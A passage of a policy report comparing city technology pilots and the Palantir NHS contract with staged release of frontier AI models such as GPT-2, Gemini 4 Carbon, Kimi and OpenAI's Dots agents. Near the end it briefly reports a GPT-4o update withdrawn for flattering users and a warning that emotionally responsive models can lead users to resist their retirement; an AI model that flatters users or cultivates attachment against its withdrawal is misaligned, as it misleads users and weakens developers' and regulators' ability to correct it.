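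But an installed base does not always prevent a city from dropping a technology. Paris got rid of 15,000 scooters and San Diego got rid of 500 plate readers. The equipment was easy to collect, and afterwards Paris still had other transport and San Diego still had lighting. An installed base seems to matter most when the technology is built into something people cannot do without.

Deciding early also meant that Toronto's residents argued about forecasts and never found out whether they would have liked the district. Kang would say the public lost its chance to judge. But a trial of a whole district would have meant building it, and the people who moved in would have had far more at stake in keeping it than scooter riders had in keeping the scooters. A city could avoid part of this dilemma by first testing the sensors on an existing street and setting a date to remove them.

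### Four features that keep the choice open

| | Stockholm | Paris | Quayside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an end date take effect? | Yes, before the vote | Yes, when the contracts ran out after the vote | Nothing had started |
| Did people know how the decision would be made? | Yes, the parties promised to follow the vote | Partly, as the vote was consultative but the mayor acted on it | No public vote |
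| Did anyone independent of the operator measure the effects? | Yes, and published the results before the vote | Less systematically, with much of the debate resting on accidents and nuisance | Nothing to measure |
| Could non-users vote? | Yes, but not suburban drivers | Yes, but few people voted | No public vote |

Stockholm's end date mattered because the charge stopped then regardless of public opinion, so its supporters had to win a vote to bring it back. England's scooter trials also had an end date, but ministers have postponed it five times. In Paris, the scooter contracts were about to expire, so the city only had to let them lapse to end the service.

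A promise about how to use a referendum's result can matter as much as the vote. In September 2014, 57 per cent of Gothenburg's voters rejected their congestion charge in a consultative referendum, and the council kept it anyway. Transport & Environment's *Rail tunnel financing saves congestion charge in Gothenburg* explains that the council wanted to protect funding for a tunnel under the city centre. The leading parties had already agreed to pay for the tunnel with the charge, so honouring the "no" vote would have left the budget short. Stockholm's politicians agreed on how to use the revenue only after the public had voted.

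A decision rule can also set a minimum turnout, which would have avoided the argument in Paris over the 7.5 per cent turnout. But a minimum lets the side that prefers the existing arrangement win by not voting. Under such a rule, the scooter companies in Paris could have told their riders not to vote, and the scooters might have stayed.

Algers (2007) describes an evaluation of about 25 projects, with baseline measurements in autumn 2004 and spring 2005, before the Stockholm charge began, and a second round in spring 2006. The national road agency was responsible for the technical design and the city for the evaluation, according to the City of Stockholm's *Facts and results from the Stockholm trial* (2006). An expert group, which Eliasson (2008) says he chaired, summarised the findings. The city had an interest in the outcome, but no company controlled the data, and anyone could read the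 reports online. Miljöavgiftskansliet (2006), the city office responsible for the trial, published the main results on 21 June and an update on 15 August, so voters had them before the September vote.

The comparison was less exact because the city had also added bus lines and train capacity four months before the charge began and kept them until the end of 2006. Stockholmers therefore voted in the referendum with the extra buses but without the charge. This probably did not change the result much, since few people were able to use the new services.

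The seven-month trial also could not show who would pay in the long run. Early studies found that high earners in Stockholm paid more than low earners. Börjesson and Fukushima (2025) used national records of what every car owner paid from 2018 to 2020 and found that the charges took a slightly larger share of income from poorer people. The authorities had raised the charge and changed some of its rules by then, so the early studies may have been right about the trial. A city that keeps a service after a successful trial has reason to check its effects again when the terms change, and perhaps to hold another vote.

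Börjesson advises cities to hold a trial and to avoid a referendum just before a charge begins. Since she supports congestion charges, this is also advice on how to get them approved, and a company with a new service would want the same timing for the same reason. Stockholm's timing was easier to defend as fair because the parties settled it before anyone knew the results, and because the opponents, who had asked for the referendum, still expected to win.

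## Do cheap government trials lead to long contracts?

Stockholm's voters could judge the congestion charge because they had lived with it for seven months. When a government agency tries out software, few people outside the agency notice, and the trial leads to a purchase instead of a vote.

### What a supplier gets for £1

Public bodies normally have to invite competing bids for large contracts. A trial that costs nothing, or £1, is usually too small to trigger that rule, so an official can accept it without looking at rivals. If the agency later holds a full competition, the trial supplier enters as the incumbent. Staff know its system, the agency's data is already in it, and the supplier has learned how the agency works and can point to results there.

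Suppose, with made-up figures, that changing supplier would cost an agency £3 million in retraining, moving data and disruption. A rival offers to do the work for £10 million, which just covers its costs. The agency is better off with the trial supplier at any price below £13 million. If the trial cost the supplier £2 million to run, giving it away pays off on average if the supplier has more than a two-in-three chance of winning the contract.

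The agency loses little in this example, since it received £2 million of work and later overpaid by £3 million at most. But changing supplier would still cost £3 million at the next renewal, or more if more staff are using the system by then.

### From an emergency deal to £330 million

Palantir is an American data-analysis company whose customers include the US military and immigration authorities. In 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) in England hired it, reportedly for £1, to help run a pandemic data store. A £23 million deal followed without competitive bidding. Foxglove, a group that campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS, challenged the deals in court. The government conceded the case in 2021 and agreed to consult the public before letting Palantir use NHS data for anything other than Covid.

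The software then spread to ordinary hospital work. In January 2022, Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust (an NHS body that runs hospitals), began using a tool for scheduling operations. NHS England, which oversees the service, paid for the tool and helped other trusts to adopt it. According to its slides, published by UKAuthority, 35 trusts had signed up by August 2023, and 26 of them were already using the tool.

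NHS England chose a supplier for its national system, the Federated Data Platform, in November 2023. The platform combines information that hospitals hold in separate systems, such as waiting lists, beds and operating theatres. According to NHS England's *Kingston hospital improving use of surgical theatres with NHS FDP*, Kingston hospital adopted the platform in April 2023, seven months before the contract existed. The hospital was evidently using the pilot tool, which NHS England now regards as part of the same product.

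| Date | Agreement with Palantir | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Emergency pandemic contract, reportedly £1 | No |
| After the emergency contract | £23 million for the pandemic data store | No |
| November 2023 | Up to £330 million over seven years | Yes |
| November 2026 | Extension of the 2023 contract to March 2029 | No, the contract allowed it |

NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes the 2023 award as an open tender in which several assessors scored the bids against set criteria. The winner was a consortium of Palantir, Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and an NHS support organisation. NHS England committed to only three years, with options to extend by two years, then one year, then another year.

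Rivals can bid in an open tender, but a company whose software is already running in 26 trusts may have an advantage over them. Palantir may also have had the best product. At a hearing in June 2026, recorded in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the health minister Preet Kaur Gill told MPs that officials had looked for British companies with the right capability and found none. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told the hearing that his organisation's technology could match anything the platform did. But his organisation plans services for a region and does not run hospitals. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief technology officer, said that most hospitals had nothing as good.

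### Did the pilot work?

*BMJ Health & Care Informatics* published a study of the Chelsea and Westminster tool in March 2026, more than two years after the national contract. Digital Health's *FDP digital scheduling tool improves theatre utilisation, finds study* reports that bookings per operating session rose from 3.5 to 3.8 in six months.

The following month *The BMJ*, a sister journal, published a critique by Rhiannon Mihranian Osborne. According to Digital Health's *Chelsea and Westminster FDP success ‘flawed’, finds analysis* (2026), Osborne pointed out that the study's baseline ended in December 2021, when the omicron wave had left hospitals short of staff and cancelling operations. Other trusts in the region declined and recovered in almost the same way. Internal NHS data showed "no meaningful difference" between trusts that had adopted the platform and those that had not.

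Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in the UK, called the article "technically accurate, engineered to mislead". He said the baseline was a 45-week trend, the study itself flagged the omicron problem, and Osborne had a long-standing ethical objection to Palantir. The BMJ's editor replied that the study acknowledged its limitations and could not establish cause and effect.

A trend before and after a change is the raw material of a method called interrupted time series. Waddell, in *Sold on data*, a student paper, credits the BMJ with using it on the pilot, though Digital Health's account describes a comparison between trusts. The method fits a straight line to the weeks before the change and extends it to predict what would have happened otherwise. In its usual form the equation is

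outcome = a + b × week + c × (1 after the change, 0 before) + d × weeks since the change.

Here b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in slope. The prediction is only as reliable as the old trend, and a slump just before the change can distort it even when the baseline is long.

Suppose a hospital does 100 operations a week for 39 weeks, then 90 a week for six weeks during an outbreak. It then installs a tool that has no effect, and goes straight back to 100. A straight line fitted to those 45 weeks slopes downwards and predicts about 91 operations a week six months after the installation. The tool therefore appears to add about nine operations a week, although the whole difference is due to the end of the outbreak. A simple average of the 45 weeks, almost 99, would have been less misleading.

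A slump near the start of the baseline would tilt the line the other way, so Mosley's 45 weeks could have made the pilot look better or worse than it was. Hospitals without the tool went through the same outbreak, so they can serve as a comparison group. The BMJ's comparison is therefore more informative than the study's trend alone, although trusts that adopted the tool may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed.

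### What has the platform achieved?

The platform's other results have the same problem. NHS England reported that trusts using its discharge-planning tool, OPTICA, had cut the average delay by 13.58 per cent for patients who stayed more than a week. The Health Foundation (2026), a health charity, compared trusts with and without the tool and found similar delays and no difference in the trend. Performance had been improving gradually before trusts adopted OPTICA and continued to improve at about the same rate afterwards. At South Tyneside and Sunderland, where NHS England had presented a 37 per cent reduction as a success, performance got markedly worse.

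Palantir responded that the charity appeared to misunderstand what the tool does, according to *Hospitals See ‘No Notable Improvement’ After Using Palantir Tool* (Childs, 2026). NHS England had studied only long stays because the tool is mainly for complex patients. That is a fair reason to choose a narrower measure, but the figures still need a comparison group. Foxglove reports that NHS England itself cautioned that its data cannot support conclusions about cause and effect.

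The waiting-list figures are harder to interpret. By March 2026 trusts had used the platform to identify 87,842 people for removal from inpatient waiting lists, according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits*. The Londoner's *Palantir cleared 183,000 patients from one hospital's waiting list. Or did it?* reports that Chelsea and Westminster claimed 183,061 removals from its outpatient list while the list was growing fast. Hennessy told MPs that such tools find people who have died, have already had treatment or no longer need it. Removing them makes the list more accurate, but the people who remain are not necessarily seen sooner.

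Estimates of the overall benefit differ widely. An MP at the June hearing recalled a minister's figure of up to £2.4 billion over time. In Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026), Mosley forecast £150 million by the end of the decade, or £5 for every pound spent. Those figures imply spending of only £30 million, less than a tenth of the contract's maximum value, so he may have been counting only part of the programme.

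The cost is also uncertain. The £330 million ceiling does not determine what each trust spends on its own staff and systems, and Hennessy said the local cost of adopting the platform was "not well established". Some trusts might reasonably hesitate to join a free national system that leaves them with later bills of unknown size.

### The choice in 2026

In June 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called reliance on Palantir "an unacceptable point of weakness" (The Next Web, *The UK is reviewing its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*). It urged ministers to use a break clause in February 2027 and replace the company with an in-house or British system (DHInsights, *NHS weighs exit from £330M Palantir data contract*, 2026). The MPs' objections included Palantir's work for American defence and immigration agencies. In July the health committee also called for an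 end to the contract, citing doubts about the platform's performance (Carroll, *Data Showing Palantir's Positive Impact on NHS Riddled With Errors*, 2026).

The name "break clause" was misleading. Ben Coleman, an MP on the health committee, put it to Gill that the contract would end in March 2027 unless the government chose to extend it, and she agreed. This resembles a sunset clause, which ought to favour people who want to stop, but the end date was of little use because nobody had prepared a replacement.

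NHS England told the hearing that the 2023 procurement had taken more than 15 months. At that pace, replacing the platform by March 2027 would have meant starting a new procurement by December 2025, or earlier to allow time to move the hospitals across. In October 2025, NHS England issued guidance that trusts should join the platform, though it later said this was not mandatory. Its review of the contract was due to finish in early autumn 2026. The final report of Imperial College London's independent evaluation is not due until 2029.

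In response to worries about lock-in, NHS England says it planned for an exit from the start. Hospitals can export their data at any time, and the contract includes terms for moving to another supplier. The NHS owns the tools it commissioned and the common data model, a standard way of describing things such as patients and beds. San Diego, by contrast, let its streetlight vendor own the processed data. Gill told MPs, "We are not locked into Palantir," and noted that the government had already stopped using the company for its Homes for Ukraine scheme.

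These protections are useful, but Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the underlying software. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault. Customers can move the contents to another bank but have to leave behind some of the tools used to create them. He agreed that the organisations with the least technology beforehand gained the most from the platform and were also the most likely to be stuck with it. Staff cuts make this worse, because an organisation that loses its data specialists depends more on the supplier's.

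Palantir argued that leaving would "harm patient care". Two NHS technology chiefs quoted by Digital Health expected disruption but thought they could move at least some of their work elsewhere. Will Monaghan, who runs technology for trusts in Leicester and Northamptonshire, said they could "lift and shift" to another platform, though it would be "incredibly disruptive". Thompson told MPs that new development would have to stop while a replacement caught up. A rushed exit would probably cause harm, but the same argument applies at every renewal and gets stronger the longer the NHS stays.

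The review concluded that a switch within four months would be too disruptive (Novara Media, *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years*, 2026). On 16 November the health minister James Frith announced a two-year extension, which he called "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026). The search for a new supplier will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, gives March 2029 as the end date and welcomes the decision as a government climbdown (*WIN*, 2026).

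The timetable may not hold. If the procurement starts in July 2027, it will finish in January 2029, two months before the contract ends, but if it starts in December, it will finish three months after. Either way, hospitals will still have to move to the new system, and the contract has two more one-year options, so another extension is likely.

Ministers seem to have had an alternative to extending Palantir's contract. Foxglove's Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, points out that the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. The government could therefore have let the contract lapse in March 2027 and still had help until March 2029, when the extension ends. The two options differ in what Palantir can do during that time. It has promised to invest more in Britain over the two years, and its chief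 lobbyist told MPs how it would use the time to "better position itself for future contracts", according to Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*.

### Is this lock-in?

An agency may sign a long contract after a cheap trial because the technology works, so the contract alone does not prove lock-in. Stronger evidence would be an agency that wants to leave but stays because of the cost of leaving. Other signs would be a supplier that raises its renewal price well above what new customers pay, or a second tender that attracts fewer serious bidders than the first.

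The NHS decision meets the first test fairly well. Ministers said they wanted to avoid over-dependence on one technology, then kept the supplier because they could not replace it in time, partly because they started procurement too late. The 2027 tender will show how many suppliers bid.

The link to the £1 contract is weaker. By June 2026, 139 trusts were using the platform, and most had joined after the competitive award. That rollout could have made any winner hard to replace. The early deals may have decided who won, since they gave Palantir experience and a working product inside the NHS. The rival bids and their scores would help show how much that mattered. A narrow win based on experience would suggest that the trial was decisive, while a wide lead on price and technical quality would suggest that it was not.

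### Chatbots for a dollar

The US government made similar deals with several suppliers. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT to each agency for $1 for a year. Anthropic offered its chatbot, Claude, to all three branches of government for $1. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and in September Elon Musk's company xAI offered Grok for 42 cents for 18 months. On those terms, the earliest offers were due to expire in August 2026.

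The price is plainly below cost, so the companies must expect to gain something else, such as later sales, publicity or goodwill in Washington. Several rivals made nearly the same offer within weeks, a safeguard the NHS did not have in 2020. In Arthur's model, a head start matters only as a lead over the alternatives. Trying three chatbots gives none of them a lead, but an agency that picks one and trains everybody on it gives that one a lead within the agency.

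Chatbots should also be easier to replace than a hospital data platform, because staff can type ordinary sentences into any chatbot. They become harder to replace when an agency connects one to its files, builds its own assistants on it or puts it through a lengthy security approval. Knowing how many agencies connected their own systems, and whether those agencies were less likely to switch, would be more useful than knowing how many signed up.

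An agency may also drop a product when the nominal price ends. Suppose the agency has 10,000 staff and the ordinary price is $20 per person per month. Its bill rises from $1 in the first year to $2.4 million in the second, and a manager who never budgeted for the increase may have to cancel. Some trials would then end in the "pilot purgatory" that vendors complain about.

A renewal at full price would be ambiguous evidence of lock-in. An agency that compared suppliers, measured the time its staff saved and paid the going rate would have made an ordinary purchase. An agency would be locked in if it renewed without a competition, at more than a new customer would pay, because its assistants would not work with another supplier. Agencies could make an ordinary purchase more likely by getting the second-year price in writing before they accept the first year, when they can still refuse without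 disrupting anyone's work.

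## Is staged release of frontier AI like a city pilot?

Before American agencies tried chatbots for a dollar, AI companies had already released them to the public through a process the companies designed themselves. A company will often open a new model to successively larger groups or remove its limits one at a time, which is known as staged release. This matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the time between stages is for watching for malicious use and studying possible harms. A good city pilot also starts small so that its sponsors can learn before they expand it.

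A full sequence has five stages, though many models skip some of them.

| Stage | Who can use the model | How the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Stop using it |
| Selected testers | Partners the developer chooses | End their access |
| Paying users | Subscribers, and businesses that build on the model | Withdraw the model and face complaints |
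| Everyone | Anyone with an account | Withdraw the model and face more complaints |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | It can't |

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take the copy back.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that OpenAI published the smallest version in February but held back the larger ones for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. A version with 355 million parameters (weights) followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

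OpenAI used the time between releases for research. In August, it announced that four outside institutions were examining GPT-2, including the still-unreleased full model. Cornell University tested whether people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The universities of Oregon and Texas studied its biases and ways of detecting its output. OpenAI said that their findings, or misuse of the August version, could change its plan to release the full model.

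In November OpenAI published the results along with the full model. People gave text from the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last doubling in size added only 0.19, compared with 0.65 for the one before, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But the Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, although the company had said in August that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. OpenAI released the model anyway, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

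Few of the city pilots were as well designed as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Outside researchers measured specific effects, and OpenAI left itself time to act on what they found. But OpenAI set no threshold that would have stopped the release, and it had less control than a city does. A city can keep rental scooters off its streets by refusing a permit, but when a lab holds back a model, somebody else may build one anyway. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

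### From holding back to releasing early

OpenAI instead opened ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) called this a "research preview" and said it wanted feedback on the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. It also described the launch as the latest step in its "iterative deployment", in which it releases successive models so that the company and society can learn from their use.

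Nothing limited the size of ChatGPT's "preview", although the word suggests a small test. According to reporting quoted by the software developer Willison (2023), OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened.

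OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with a larger version each time, and paused for research between them. Under iterative deployment, it can release a model widely and apply the lessons to the next one. When it does, the public is part of the test from the first day. Like Uber, ChatGPT reached the public quickly, but OpenAI had no permit system to evade.

In a 2023 statement, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, pass regulation and "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". It promised to change its plans significantly if the risks of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. It also supported independent audits before new releases and public consultation on major decisions.

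OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives another reason for staged release. The company had once expected AGI, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, to arrive suddenly. On that view, it made sense to treat weak models such as GPT-2 with more caution than they seemed to need, as practice. By 2025 OpenAI expected a series of steadily more useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. It concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", though it said it might limit some future models to trusted users.

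OpenAI was more definite by November 2025, when its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that AI at around the level people already had "should diffuse everywhere", with minimal extra regulation for most uses. In April 2026 its chief executive, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

In 2023, OpenAI presented early release as a way for people to find out what they wanted. Two years later, it recommended that they have the technology everywhere. British ministers made a similar shift on e-scooters, from asking whether to legislate to asking only how. OpenAI still said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them.

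GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that is also weak evidence that the caution was a mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that nobody knew in 2019 what the full model would do. OpenAI went slowly to find out while it could still stop.

### Three releases in autumn 2026

On 28 October 2026, Google opened its Gemini 4 Carbon model to cybersecurity defenders it had selected. Its own staff had already been using the model, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Google wanted to gather feedback and improve its guardrails, the limits on what the model will do, before a wider release. On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the US,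 according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, put Kimi K3.1 Pro straight into its apps and opened it to developers. The company promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day that they were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The company had first reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

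OpenAI's Dots are agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and keep working between chats. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they were at first available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, and that OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. OpenAI had tried them with selected Plus subscribers in November, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

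| Release | Early stage | Wider stage | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019, smallest version | November 2019, full model | 9 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon's predecessor | 30 September 2026, selected defenders | 13 October, developers and paying consumers | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, selected defenders | 10 November, developers and paying consumers | 13 days |
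| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026, apps and developers | 4 November, open weights | 11 days |
| Dots | September 2026, Pro subscribers | 2 December, Plus subscribers | 2 to 3 months |

Eleven or thirteen days may be long enough to find gaps in a model's guardrails, but it is too short to learn much about the effects on society. Substantial research of that kind takes several weeks, months or sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Google's two intervals were identical, which may be a coincidence, but they would probably have differed if the results of the early stage had determined its length. Moonshot announced its deadline for releasing the weights on the day it launched the model.

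Altman told Ortiz that Dots started with Pro subscribers because the agents need a lot of computing power and because a limited start would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI said it expanded access because it had made the agents more efficient. In that respect, the tiers resemble price levels more than stages of testing.

### Would an agent be hard to give up?

Someone who only asks a chatbot questions can switch to another by opening a different website, but an agent takes longer to replace. According to Ortiz, Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager, and American subscribers can have them make purchases, subject to approval. OpenAI also plans to give each one an email address. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that they will take on "ongoing responsibilities" and learn how each user likes things done. Every account a user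 connects makes the agent more useful and harder to leave, which is the mechanism behind path dependence.

Suppose a rival's agent would save a user one more hour a month than her current one, but she would need eight hours to connect her accounts and teach it her habits. Switching would save her time only if the rival stayed ahead for more than eight months. If companies overtake each other every few months, she would do better to keep her current agent. Users can therefore be locked in to one company even when competition between models is fierce. If she could export what her agent had learned and set up the new one in two hours, switching would save her time after two months.

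Businesses already depend on particular models to some degree. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations that rely on an older model continued access to it for "a limited transition period". This helps them adapt, but OpenAI decides how long the access lasts.

OpenAI is also letting businesses try Dots at no extra cost. Ortiz says the free period ends on 13 January and Dots will then be on by default, but according to OpenAI's announcement they are already on by default for its Enterprise plan. Either way, an organisation that does nothing gets the agents, whereas a temporary permit ends if nobody acts. Ortiz, a former sceptic whom Dots won over, thinks OpenAI hopes these customers will "become hooked".

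Dots have been available for only about three months, so nobody can yet show that users are locked in. Users can watch, redirect or stop an agent's tasks, and they can still do the tasks themselves. Going back to doing the work without agents would be harder for a firm that had reorganised around them or let staff go. Any lock-in will probably be to agents in general or to one company's accounts, because the underlying models keep changing. Similarly, scooters stayed in Santa Monica after the first company to offer them there had to leave.

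### The protest over GPT-4o

The clearest evidence about constituencies comes from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users, who protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying customers got the old model back as an option.

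In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One user had treated it as "my partner in my creative business". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who said the older model felt "like a friend of my heart". Others complained only that the new model reasoned badly.

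Lai concludes that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. The evidence is that posts mentioning lost choice tended to mention rights, but people who write about one are likely to write about the other anyway. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters cared about but not how many users agreed with them.

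On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creativity that users had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates support for GPT-4o. For instance, if only paying users could select it and they made up one user in twenty, 2 per cent of those who had the option were choosing it. This time the company retired the model as planned. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the GPT-5.1 models, which it had improved in response to the protest, left ChatGPT less than a month later.

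The protesters therefore won about six months and some influence over the next models. Uber's riders achieved more, partly because Uber shared their goal and organised them, whereas GPT-4o's users organised themselves against the company that made it. This report has no evidence of an AI developer rallying users against a government, although a company that talks to its users every day clearly could.

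The episode is more worrying as a sign of what might happen if a model had to be withdrawn for safety reasons. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users too much. In a later discussion of ChatGPT's safety, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The paper treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment, though the people in Lai's sample who relied on GPT-4o for their work also had practical reasons to object. A regulator that ordered a popular model withdrawn would face similar protests, and the developer might side with the protesters.

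### What only the developers know

Users could not check OpenAI's 0.1 per cent figure, and they could not always tell which model they were using. Wu describes how ChatGPT began in September 2025 to pass some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected. Outsiders can no longer test the later version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. Developers could use it until 17 February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish a fixed copy, and the latest fixed copy available to them dates from November 2024. Anyone who wants to check whether the protesters were right about the later version therefore cannot compare it with its successors. San Francisco, by contrast, could get old traffic speeds from a company that had kept them.

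The records from a limited stage also belong to the developer. OpenAI knows which tasks Pro subscribers gave their Dots in the autumn, how often they had to stop one and what went wrong. A legislator deciding whether such agents should make purchases would have to ask the company for those records. Even with full access, the legislator would be looking at people who chose to pay at least $100 a month, much as San Francisco's first scooter survey covered riders who were not typical of the city.

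City officials can see a scooter on the day it arrives, but an AI company's staff may use a powerful model for some time before anyone outside knows it exists. Google had not yet published a technical report when it announced Carbon, as Franzen notes. On the same day, however, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on its index, with 59 points to 58 for its closest rival. Outsiders can therefore measure what a model can do before its public release, but they still cannot see what people do with it.

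Open weights change this balance. After Kimi's launch, Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until it published the weights. Any well-equipped laboratory can now test the model, including how well the reduction in its hacking ability holds up. But Moonshot cannot see how people use the copies they download. The developer of a hosted model has nearly all the evidence about its use, while there may be nobody who has that evidence for an open-weight model.

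### Where the comparison breaks down

Chicago's delivery robots must leave after May 2027 if the council does nothing, whereas AI companies can keep releasing models if legislatures do nothing, because no authority issues a permit that could lapse. The developer decides when each stage of a release begins and ends, and judges the results. Governments do have some influence. Ortiz reports that Dots reached the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland late because regulatory approvals took extra time. Legislators have also proposed stronger rules, but for now companies mostly set their own conditions.

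Releasing a model's weights, unlike running a city pilot, also can't be undone. Paris got rid of 15,000 scooters when the contracts ran out, but Moonshot could not recall the copies of Kimi. All the useful testing therefore has to happen before release. Developers may also lose control earlier than they planned. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

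New models also arrive faster than anyone can evaluate the old ones. Carbon came 15 days after Google opened its predecessor to the public. The British government published its first national evaluation of e-scooters a year after the data ended. On that schedule, a study of an AI model would describe one that few people still used. Lai's paper on the protest of August 2025 was due at a conference in April 2026, two months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Frequent releases do have one advantage for the public, since each new model gives governments another chance to set conditions.

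An early stage can also protect people who are not in it. A city pilot cannot, because the first 200 scooters on a street do not protect anybody from the next 10,000. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders with early access repair five a day. If the model opens to everyone after 13 days, defenders will have repaired 65 flaws, and attackers can exploit the other 35. Without the early stage, attackers could have exploited all 100. With another week, defenders would have repaired them all.

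The benefit is smaller if attackers already have a similar model or if people are slow to install the repairs. It also depends on how long the stage lasts. The company decides that, and it earns little from the model while it waits. Google led its closest rival by one point, so it had a commercial reason to keep the stage short.

### Test subjects or participants?

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi called iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure" in *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and it tests the product on volunteers who have given informed consent. Mizrahi wants AI companies to carry the same burden of proof.

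"Empty" goes too far, because releases have exposed problems that companies then fixed. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after its release, for example. But that also supports Mizrahi's complaint, since it was users who encountered the fault. The consent argument is strongest for people who never chose to use the product. ChatGPT's users signed up for it, and OpenAI had published a list of its limitations, including wrong answers that sound plausible. But someone who receives a convincing fraudulent email written with a chatbot has not agreed to anything, just as a pedestrian has not agreed to a scooter trial.

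The comparison with drugs has limits too. A drug has a defined use and mainly affects the patient, while people use a general-purpose model in ways that no one could list before a trial. Developers therefore have good reason to learn from real use, but less reason to start with a million people, since a smaller group would also turn up surprises. OpenAI's partners found some of GPT-2's dangers before the full model was public.

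OpenAI's claim that gradual release teaches people about AI also has some support. Millions of people have a view on chatbots that they could not have formed from a policy paper, as Kang argued about Uber's riders. There is much less evidence for the claim that gradual release lets people decide collectively what they want, because no one asks them at any step in the process. Altman writes that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". Yet Google and OpenAI chose the dates when Carbon and Dots moved to the next group.

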